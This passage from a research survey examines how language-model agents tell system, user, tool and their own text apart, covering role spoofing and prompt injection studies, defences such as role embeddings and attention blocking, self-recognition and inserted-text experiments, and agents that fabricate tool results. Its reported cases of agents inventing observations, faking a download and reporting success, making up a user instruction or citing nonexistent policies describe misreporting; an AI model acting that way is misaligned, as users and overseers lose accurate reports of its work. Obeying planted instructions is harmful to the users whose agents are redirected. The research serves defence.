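The researchers also tested four models on 200 conversations, since one conversation with one model is little evidence. User messages in user tags scored between 84% and 99.7% as user text. The same messages in tool tags still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, while their score as tool text rose from at most 5% to between 9% and 20%. The tags had some effect, but style had a much larger one. The models' own answers scored at least 85% as assistant text even in tool tags. This result is related to whether a model can recognise its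 own writing.

A text's position, like its style, can outweigh its tag. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the beginning of the context scored almost 100% as system text even without tags, and the score fell as the text went on. A real system message placed 100 tokens into the context scored only about 5%. The model seems to have learned to go by position because system messages normally come first.

### What a probe can establish

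Rewording gives better evidence that style causes these scores. A second model rephrased passages in user messages that sounded like the first model's reasoning, using ordinary language but keeping the argument. The passages' average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%, and most of the reworded text registered as user text. Making only the sentence structure more conventional lowered the score to 42%, while changing only the pronouns lowered it to 75%.

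The rewording also reduced how often models acted on the passages, from 61% of cases to 10%, although the argument was the same. Text that imitates a trusted role can thus gain that role's authority.

The scores also help to predict behaviour when no one is imitating another speaker. In 160 cases where system and user instructions conflicted, the researchers compared how strongly the context registered as system text and as user text. This comparison predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on length.

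However, a probe measures only one aspect of a hidden state. A passage in user tags may score 85% as reasoning while the hidden state also encodes the user tags in some other way. The probe can't rule this out, because it learned the effect of tags on neutral web text, where style and tag never conflicted. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that style strongly affects a signal that predicts the model's behavior.

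In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes and applied them to two newer models to measure how much outside text containing instructions registered as system text. This score separated such text from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.82 and 0.80 when the model followed the instructions, and 0.63 and 0.76 when it didn't. A measure of the models' attention did better on the instructions they followed, at 0.95 and 0.89.

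A model can also detect a problem without acting on it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of 634 cases in which a small model's hidden states indicated that a tool result contained a planted instruction. In 47% of these cases, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action.

### Asking the model who wrote a passage

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They picked a few words that occurred only once in a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The content suggested the wrong role in some conversations, while in others it was random web text and only the formatting was misleading.

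Models differed in which cue led to errors. Misleading formatting caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to give wrong answers, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content than by formatting. Most models seem to use both cues, so style doesn't always dominate as it did in the probe study.

The correct method is simple, since a model only has to find the latest genuine marker and read the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with just two layers can do this without error in any conversation up to a fixed length. The same small network can also follow two other rules, and the table shows when each one gives the right role:

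| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Misleading formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go by content** | Right | Wrong | Right |
| **Go by any formatting** | Right | Right | Wrong |
| **Go by genuine markers only** | Right | Right | Right |

Training mostly uses ordinary conversations, where all three rules agree, so the data doesn't favour the correct one. In a toy version of the training process, a small model first identified speakers almost entirely by content. After further training on misleading content, it used formatting instead, but didn't distinguish genuine markers from other formatting.

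A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed a similar pattern. Training it to withstand misleading formatting didn't help at all against misleading content. Training it on misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of misleading formatting, but only to about 36%.

The text in a language model's context is labeled with its source, unlike human memories in the source-monitoring framework. The model often infers the source from cues such as style instead, because during training this inference nearly always matched the label. Some of these cues resemble the traces of mental work that people rely on. For example, gpt-oss-20b's hidden states respond to the style of someone working through a problem.

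The harness can compare the source that the model infers for a piece of text with the true one. Edelman and colleagues trained probes for the inferred source on conversations of random tokens, in which only the tags carried information. If such a probe classifies part of a tool result as user text, the harness can detect that the model has mistaken the source. These probes separated ordinary tool results from misleading ones almost perfectly. But they detect only confusion about roles, and a model can also follow an instruction that it correctly attributes to a tool.

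### Ranking the speakers

The most common way to make labels matter is to train models on an instruction hierarchy, an order of authority among roles that Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) formalises it by giving each instruction a number, with 0 for the highest authority. If the system message specifies JSON and the user asks for plain text, the model should answer in JSON because the system's instruction is numbered 0 and the user's is numbered 1.

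This order ranks sources by whose commands the agent should follow, not by how good their evidence is. A tool's result ranks below the user's words because a web page shouldn't be able to give the agent orders. But when the user asks for the temperature in London, the tool's result is the best evidence in the context. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still present its own guess at the temperature as a measurement.

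*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training can never guarantee the separation. If a model identifies commands only from a single stream of tokens, there will always be a chance that it treats some outside text as a command. This claim seems too strong for models with reserved markers, because outside text can't contain those markers and the two-layer network shows that a transformer can rely on them alone. But there is not yet a training method that reliably produces such a network.

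Better markers might help. *LTBD* (2026) proposes four learned ones, which mark the beginning and end of the trusted instructions and of the outside data. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent these markers, so it takes little compute. However, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that in any such scheme only a few tokens carry the label. The label's influence is likely to fade when thousands of other tokens follow, as when a model summarises a novel.

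### A source signal on every token

Wu and colleagues therefore add the label to every token. A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Their method adds a second list that depends on the role:

$$e_m = E^{\text{token}}[x_m] + E^{\text{role}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is its role, which can be system, user, outside data or the model's own output. A "4" from the weather service therefore has a different input embedding from a "4" that the model wrote. With four roles and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 parameters to a model that may have 8 billion.

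The models became better at ignoring instructions they shouldn't follow, with average gains of up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Their general ability to follow instructions stayed the same or improved. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method by adding another learned signal for each role, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it by combining role embeddings with markers for five levels of authority.

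*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a rotation instead of an addition. It leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged, but splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The model learns to use it during ordinary training, without examples of misleading text.

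The main test puts an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. Models with the rotation scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than models with ordinary markers, with little change in general usefulness. Giving the unrelated instructions in the data unrotated embeddings made the model carry them out almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself affects behaviour.

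Wu and colleagues' method brought no consistent improvement in these tests. With it, probes could perfectly separate instructions from data at the first layer, but in later layers they did hardly better than with ordinary markers. After a rotation, the separation lasted through more layers. The two studies used some of the same models, so their disagreement probably comes from differences in training or testing. Both tested only single exchanges, and Zverev and colleagues distinguish only instructions from data, so the two studies' results don't show whether an agent can tell its own earlier statements from tool results over a long task.

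### Blocking attention to outside text

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and let the label control what the model can read. They use four classes of text: the system's instructions, the model's own output, text from the user or another permitted source, and untrusted outside text. Each token gets an embedding for its class, and the class also changes how much attention one token pays to another:

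$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first term is the usual attention score, which measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The second depends only on the classes $r_i$ and $r_j$. It starts out strongly negative when token $i$ is the model's own or the user's and token $j$ is untrusted. Suppose a user's token and an untrusted token are equally relevant, so each would get half of the attention. If $B$ is $-5$ for the untrusted token, its share falls to about 0.7%.

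On three benchmarks unlike the training data, the original LLaMA-3-8B followed 17% to 24% of planted instructions. Training it without the new components reduced this to between 0.3% and 8.6%, and training it on the same examples with them reduced it to at most 0.03%.

In a comparison of general usefulness, a judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 49% of the time for LLaMA, 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 43% for Mistral-7B, where 50% means equal quality. These results required a first round of training on 105,000 varied examples to adapt the models to the new components. Without that round, the models resisted planted instructions equally well, but the judge preferred their answers at most 29% of the time.

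The block on attention accounted for most of the model's resistance to planted instructions. When the researchers removed it from the finished LLaMA model but kept the class embeddings, the model followed between 68% and 90% of them, far more than before any training. So this model had not learned to read a passage and treat it as data. The result doesn't prove that embeddings are useless, because training doesn't push a model to learn what the label means when the model can hardly attend to untrusted text.

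The labels in the training examples were also more precise than a harness could normally make them. They marked the planted instruction as untrusted and the rest of the document as permitted. A harness that fetches a web page has no way to detect which sentence someone planted, so it would have to give the whole page one label.

If the London agent's harness labels the weather service as untrusted, the model can barely read the "4°C" but can still fully read any guess it wrote earlier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate outside content, and suggest dividing sources into finer classes. The harness could then label the weather service as trusted, but the block would no longer protect the agent from an instruction hidden in the service's reply.

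## Can a language model recognise its own earlier output?

The London agent's note, "London, 12°C", may come back a day later as the contents of a file. The harness correctly tags it as a tool result, because a tool read the file, but the model wrote the words. A developer can also write text in the assistant's turn, which is then tagged as the assistant's although the model didn't write it. In both cases the role tag doesn't show who wrote the text, so it would help if the model could recognise its own writing.

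A language model can't directly detect whether it wrote a token in its context. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software draws one and adds it to the context. The model's later computation depends only on the tokens in the context, so if someone else inserts the same token that the software would have drawn, its later hidden states are the same. The model has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a user's message that already contained the word, or the text's resemblance to something the model would write.

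### The word-pair task in language models

Ranjan and colleagues gave six open models the word-pair task that psychologists use with people. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. For half of the pairs, the model copied a second word supplied by the user, and for the rest it made one up. It then had to name the source of each second word and rate its confidence.

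In the first experiment, the models answered the question either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six identified their own words every time, which was easy because the incomplete pair was still in their context. They did less well on supplied words, mainly because of "reading hallucinations", in which a model fails to copy the word it has just received. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63% of cases when it did the whole task in one reply. A model that reads "bacon and eggs" and writes "bacon and cheese" has made up the second word, so it isn't clearly wrong to call the word its own.

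Models that copied the word correctly usually got its source right too. Gemma 3 12B was an exception. With the task spread over several turns, its copying errors fell to 10%, but it attributed only 54% of the correctly copied words to the user, barely better than guessing.

In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked where the words came from. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. People show the same tendency, but they correctly identify far more of their own words than the models did.

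Such figures mix the ability to tell sources apart with a preference for one answer, a problem that the processing-tree model also addresses. Ranjan and colleagues separated the two with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{share of own words called "mine"}) - z(\text{share of supplied words called "mine"})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a model answers "user" 70% of the time, regardless of the word. It gets 70% of the supplied words right, but its $d'$ is 0 because it calls 30% of the supplied words and 30% of its own words "mine". A model that calls 84% of its own words and 16% of the supplied words "mine" has a $d'$ of about 2.

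Without feedback, most of the models had a $d'$ near 0, so they were practically guessing, and they leaned towards "user". Llama 3.3 did much better, with a $d'$ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

The other models' failure is surprising because a model can do the task without any feeling of authorship, just by finding the first word in the earlier conversation and checking whether the user had put a second word next to it. The researchers left the context length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of some long conversations. But this probably can't explain all the failures, since most models also failed with only 10 pairs.

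In half of the runs, the next message told the model whether its last answer had been right. Accuracy on the model's own words rose from 38% to 57%, while accuracy on supplied words fell from 76% to 57%. The average of the two hardly changed (57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it), so feedback mostly removed the bias towards answering "user". The effect varied widely between models. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to a $d'$ of 2.3. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, so it was systematically giving the wrong answer, which it could only do if it distinguished the sources to some extent. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a reading hallucination by 3.7.

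The models' confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct. On a scale from 1 to 6, it averaged 0.06 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback after 10 pairs, but the probability that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one was 34%, when chance would give 50%. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of words. Among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked its accuracy better than before.

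### Which of these texts is mine?

A paragraph may have enough style to identify its author, though a single word has almost none. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could recognise their own texts among texts written by all ten. Most rarely claimed any text as their own, and scored below the 90% they would have reached by always answering "no". When asked to name the author, they did little better than chance.

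Other researchers had found that models recognise their own text well. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute the disagreement to differences in how researchers posed the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety-related answers and code. A model either judged one text or chose between two, and the texts appeared either in a user's message or as the assistant's earlier turns.

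Models did best when they could compare two texts in a user's message. They did worst with a single text in the assistant's turn, where every model scored within five percentage points of chance after the researchers adjusted for differences in quality between authors. This second setup is the closest to an agent rereading its own history.

The adjustment matters because models tend to claim the better text as their own. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's quality by its Elo score, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. With a 100-point lead, people prefer the stronger model's answer about 64% of the time. When models had to identify their own text from two in a user's message, their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points of lead over the other model. They were almost always right against much weaker models and worse than chance against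 stronger ones. When the researchers instead asked which text was better, the answers followed nearly the same pattern.

Differences in quality don't fully explain how models recognise their own text. For two texts in a user's message by equally rated authors, estimated accuracy was above chance in 21 of 23 set-ups, and reliably so in 17. The remaining cue might be style, but the researchers didn't control for length or correctness, so a model that usually writes long answers could also have succeeded by choosing the longer text.

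They then trained three small models to claim their own texts. The training used one version of the test, but accuracy generally improved on the others too. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts by a Qwen model as its own. When it later ranked answers from many models, it placed that Qwen model's answers 1.14 positions higher than before. Training can therefore make a model recognise another model's style well but mistake the texts for its own.

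### Does self-preference show self-recognition?

Language models often judge other models' work, and several studies have found that they favour their own. They may recognise it, or they may simply prefer familiar text, whose words they can easily predict.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that familiarity didn't fully explain the bias. Even among the outputs that judges found most predictable, self-preference measured 1.48 on a set of programming tasks but only 1.03 on a set of health questions, where 1 means no bias. The bias was stronger for outputs that the judge had identified as its own.

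A judge doesn't have to recognise its own text if the prompt names the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own texts an average score of 5.16 when the label was correct, and 4.60 when the label attributed the texts to another model. The label had a significant effect on scores, but the true author did not. Similarly, in the experiment with city latitudes, Gemma gave extra weight to its earlier answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's.

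Much of the measured self-preference may come from judges' uncertainty on hard questions. A judge that finds a question hard is likely both to answer it badly and to choose badly between two answers, so it will sometimes prefer its own wrong answer without any favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges' preference for their own answers with their preference for matching answers from other models. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. Self-preference is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its own output.

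### Less uncertainty about its own text

A model might react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in how uncertain a model is about the next token. They measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, $H$ is 0.69. If it gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01, $H$ is only 0.06.

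Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Because this held for all five models, one model writing more predictably than the rest can't explain the result.

The effect depends on size. It was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion. It also depends on training. OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is available at several stages, and each version read its own text:

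| Training stage | Is the model less uncertain about its own text than about others'? |
|---|---|
| **Prediction of ordinary text only** | No |
| **Then imitation of example answers** | Only in the assistant's turn |
| **Then training on preferred and rejected answers** | Yes, with any role tag or none |
| **Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** | Yes, by a larger margin |

Oddly, the effect appears at the second stage, even though the example answers didn't come from the model itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident in those turns, so its own text contains fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still.

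They tested the second half of this idea by adding one token to a text and measuring how the uncertainty changed. The surprise of a token is $S = -\ln p$, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "were" a probability of 0.6, "lived" 0.3 and "built" 0.1. The entropy is then 0.90, and the surprises are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. If the software draws tokens according to these probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy. The new entropy $H'$ roughly followed

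$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

A token more surprising than expected, such as "built", made the model less certain about what came next, and a less surprising one made it more certain. The sensitivity $a$ was similar in chats and in web text, and also in a model without the later training. But $\beta$ was clearly negative only in chats, where uncertainty fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. This may be partly because the token the researchers added in chats was the first of an answer, which can settle a lot about the rest.

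Changing the model's hidden states along the direction that represents surprise also changed its uncertainty, so surprise is at least part of the cause. The effect therefore looks more like familiarity than recognition of an author. A model's own text is predictable to it, and any other equally predictable text should have a similar effect.

In one experiment, when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, rather than the model itself, wrote the assistant's turns in a conversation, the model represented surprise and uncertainty along almost unrelated directions. So its hidden states differ between its own text and at least some text it didn't write. But the difference may reflect the weaker writing of such a small Qwen model.

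### Noticing inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models directly whether someone had tampered with their earlier output. The test questions offered harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model continued from there, they asked it whether all of the assistant's text was its own.

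Claude Opus 4.5 reported between 9% and 35% of insertions that argued for the answer it didn't favour, depending on where they were placed. It never disowned its own text. Four of the other models almost never reported anything. Gemini 3 Flash reported some insertions, but it also disowned its own reasoning in 8% of cases.

The wording of the question greatly affected how many insertions models reported. With the most helpful prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures underestimate what it could detect. Warning models in advance also led them to report more insertions, but it increased false alarms too.

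A model can also depart from inserted text by returning to the answer it normally gives. One would expect this to happen mostly when the model has noticed the insertion, but across all models and conditions the correlation between the two was only 0.08. For Claude Opus 4.5, they came apart in about a third of cases or more:

| Where the text was | Reported it but followed it | Departed from it but didn't report it |
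|---|---|---|
| **Start of the answer** | 28% | 12% |
| **Reasoning** | 11% | 25% |
| **Complete earlier turn** | 4% | 28% |

Reporting inserted text and departing from it seem to depend on different cues. In one set of tests, the model itself had written the inserted text in a separate conversation, where researchers asked it to argue for a given answer. Another model then reworded the text without changing the argument. The rewording multiplied the odds of reporting the insertion by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but had practically no effect on whether models departed from the text. The odds of departing were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued for the answer the model didn't favour.

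The Claude models therefore relied largely on style, while Gemini 3 Flash relied largely on content. Rewording the text made no difference to Gemini's reports, but an answer it didn't favour raised the odds of a report by a factor of 3.7. So a "not me" report can reflect either the style of a text or the answer it argues for, depending on the model.

Longer transcripts contain more cues, many of them unrelated to authorship. On real programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. The testing software had also put hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its judgement, and removing them changed the results substantially.

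To avoid such clues, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, in which one assistant turn was either original or replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the conversations came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written even the original turns. The test is useful for measuring whether a model notices an out-of-place turn, but it doesn't measure whether the model knows what it wrote. Models that were only asked to continue the conversation hardly ever mentioned the replacement.

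### Changing what the model had in mind

In an earlier paper, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated what a model consults when it decides whether it meant to say something. The experiment used Anthropic's Claude models and worked like this:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to say which word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer.
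3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answers that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the conversation, but adds a pattern that represents bread to the model's hidden states while it reads the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model now often accepts "bread" as intended, and may make up a reason for having thought of it.

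Lindsey obtained the pattern by asking the model to talk about bread, recording its hidden states, and subtracting the average hidden states for other words.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for a different word, which didn't make the model accept the answer, so the disturbance alone didn't explain the effect. Adding the right pattern only after the inserted word didn't work either. The model was therefore using what its hidden states had contained before the answer, and wasn't just more willing to talk about bread when the question came. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect.

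Asvin G. and Lindsey later ran a related test on an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone had written the beginning of its answer. The model stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and these normally stay fixed. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's question with those for a different question, "Describe haggis", without changing the visible text.

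The replacement worked in both directions. When the model had freely chosen another food, the replacement could make it report that someone had inserted its answer. The same happened in all eight topics tested, such as sports and inventions, with at least one choice of timing. When they had really inserted a text about haggis, the replacement made the model accept it. In the five topics where the model had reliably reported such insertions, the probability of a report was originally between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and to below 0.01 for the other four.

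The results of both experiments fit together well:

| Text in the assistant's turn | Did the model write it there? | Does it fit what the hidden states suggest? | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Bread", inserted** | No | No | Usually disowns it |
| **"Bread", inserted after the pattern for bread** | No | Yes | Accepts it more often |
| **Its own choice of food** | Yes | Yes | Accepts it |
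| **Its own choice, with the haggis question stored** | Yes | No | Can disown it |
| **Haggis text, inserted, with the haggis question stored** | No | Yes | Accepts it |

The verdict follows the third column, not the second. The model apparently compares the answer with what it was going to say, or with a likely answer to the question. These are hard to separate because a model that is about to answer has already computed which answers are likely. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recalling a stored intention and recomputing what the model would have said.

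The model seems to make this comparison by a different route from the one that makes it more certain about its own text, which uses a representation of surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the replacement into a part that lay along the directions for surprise and uncertainty, and the rest. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The replacement also worked when they made it only after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it, so the model seems to make the comparison on demand. A separate, on-demand comparison could be why models often react to inserted text without reporting it, although Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the route in only one model, with short, simple prompts.

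### Can a model tell an injected thought from its input?

These experiments assume that a model has some access to its own earlier hidden states. Lindsey tested this more directly by telling a model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asking whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In another test, models could repeat a sentence exactly and also name an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected while they read it, so the concept hadn't replaced the text. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

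Attempts to reproduce the injected-thought test in open models have had mixed results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then asked it about them. This resembles the bread experiment, because the model had to rely on stored results. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection. When the prompt included a document on how a model might have access to such results, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. But the same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no success with that larger model.

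Researchers also disagree about what models detect when they succeed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could notice that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and often made up a common, concrete one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did better when it could choose from a list of nine concepts. It identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

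In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which a sentence in the user's message told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell manipulated text from an injected thought. They might have been detecting only that something was odd.

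Singh and colleagues don't conclude that these models can't introspect, and they couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used. They also note that a model could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. But the failure is serious for an agent that has to keep track of sources, because the models couldn't tell a concept the user had put in the text from one that had appeared in their hidden states without any input.

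### An unlikely word of its own

In any of these experiments, a model can be right more often than chance without recognising authorship itself. It can rely on style, quality, whether the content is what it would have generated, or stray clues such as formatting tags, because each of these often correlates with authorship.

An experiment could separate authorship from likelihood by sampling an unlikely word as the model's real answer in some trials and inserting a likely word that the model didn't write in others. A model that kept track of authorship would accept the unlikely word as its own and reject the inserted one. But a language model's hidden states depend only on the tokens, so it should accept the inserted word and reject its own, unless it had written down its intention beforehand. Written reasoning would be better evidence of what the model meant to say, if the software keeps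 it in the context and nobody has tampered with it.

The models in these experiments range from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Stronger models exist as of December 2026 and may well do better, since the reaction to a model's own text grew with model size and the most capable Claude models did best in Lindsey's tests. But a better sense of style or likelihood would help little with a note as short and ordinary as "London, 12°C".

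## Why do agents report tool results they never received?

The model wrote the note "London, 12°C" because it kept generating text when it should have waited for the weather tool. Most tool-using agents follow a loop of acting and observing, often called ReAct. In this loop, the model has to stop generating after each request so that the harness can run the tool and add the result.

The model doesn't stop by itself after requesting a tool call. Its instructions show that an observation follows each request, so the most likely next text is a plausible observation. *For lesson 1*, a post on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a real case in which a user asked an agent how much a toy poodle weighs. The agent had a tool for looking up dog weights and was supposed to pause after each request.

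| What the model wrote | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| **A thought that it needs the average weight of a toy poodle** | The same |
| **A request to run the tool for "Toy Poodle"** | The same |
| **The word "PAUSE"** | Generation stops and the harness runs the tool |
| **An "observation", followed by an answer** | The harness inserts the real result, and the model answers from it |

After writing "PAUSE", a model keeps generating text unless it ends its turn or the harness cuts it off. The user had replaced the lesson's model with another one, which apparently kept generating.

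### The model or the harness?

Gurram measured how often agents invent results, using 13 models and simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same request, so a program called the validator can compute what the tool should have returned and compare it with the values in the agent's answer.

On the same tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with a simple text-matching method, which accepted answers that mentioned the right city or event, and 5.6% with the validator. The model had run no tool in 94% of these tasks. Human annotators also accepted some plausible results for which no tool had run. These made up eight of the 18 cases Gurram examined in which the annotators and the validator disagreed. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, not the correct values.

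Rates of invented results come from a separate rule, which flags a run if no tool returned anything but the agent still reports a result in its answer. They range from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. The true rates are probably higher, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

Gurram's harness set no stopping point for the model's text. If that text contained a final answer, the harness delivered the answer and ignored any tool request. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' runs. In 462 of those, the model had requested a tool, but the harness ignored the request because the same piece of text also contained a final answer.

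Changing the harness can therefore change the behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model writes requests in a dedicated format that the software recognises. The model also matters, as GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs in this harness. A figure like 42.5% therefore describes a model in a particular harness, not the model alone.

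Simulating the tools doesn't seem to cause the invented results. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, the rate of invented results was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. None of the 13 models in the main study is newer than 2025, so the study's rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

An agent that stops at the right moment to wait for a tool can still invent a result if the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and made every call return something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or withheld the value for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

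| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| **An error message or a timeout** | 0% |
| **"OK", with the response cut off** | 3.5% |
| **"OK", with an empty result** | 8.1% |
| **"OK", without the field it needed** | 14.0% |
| **"OK", with outdated or unavailable data** | 18.6% |
| **"OK", with unreadable characters** | 23.3% |
| **"OK", with the value redacted** | 45.3% |

The model reported failures honestly when the tool returned an explicit error, but often went wrong when it had to detect the failure itself. Some of these wrong replies aren't source errors. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" and the model says that the balance is "#Zx!!", it has accurately repeated what it observed but mistakenly treated it as a balance. Sethi and colleagues count such replies together with invented balances, which probably raises the figures for unreadable and redacted values in particular.

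A similar gap may explain a problem users reported with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) reports that the agent sometimes runs several tools at once and cancels the rest when one fails. Some results then come back empty, and the model fills in what it expected. In one case, it also made up an instruction from the user. Users said the problem disappeared or became much rarer when they switched back to Opus 4.7. A developer who sells a handbook on the subject collected these complaints, so they show that the failure occurs in a recent model but not how often.

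An invented result can also outlast the conversation. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't download a file, made up its contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. Like the London note, such a file can later be read back as a real tool result.

### Does training in reasoning make it worse?

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models invent tools as well as results. Each request required a particular tool, one of 296 in the study, that the model did not have. In one condition, the user asked for the tool by name, but the model had no tools. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the correct response was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

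They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on tasks that required tools, either with or without a written reasoning step before each call:

| Training | Errors with no tool | Errors with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| **Tool use without reasoning** | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| **Reasoning, then tool use** | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

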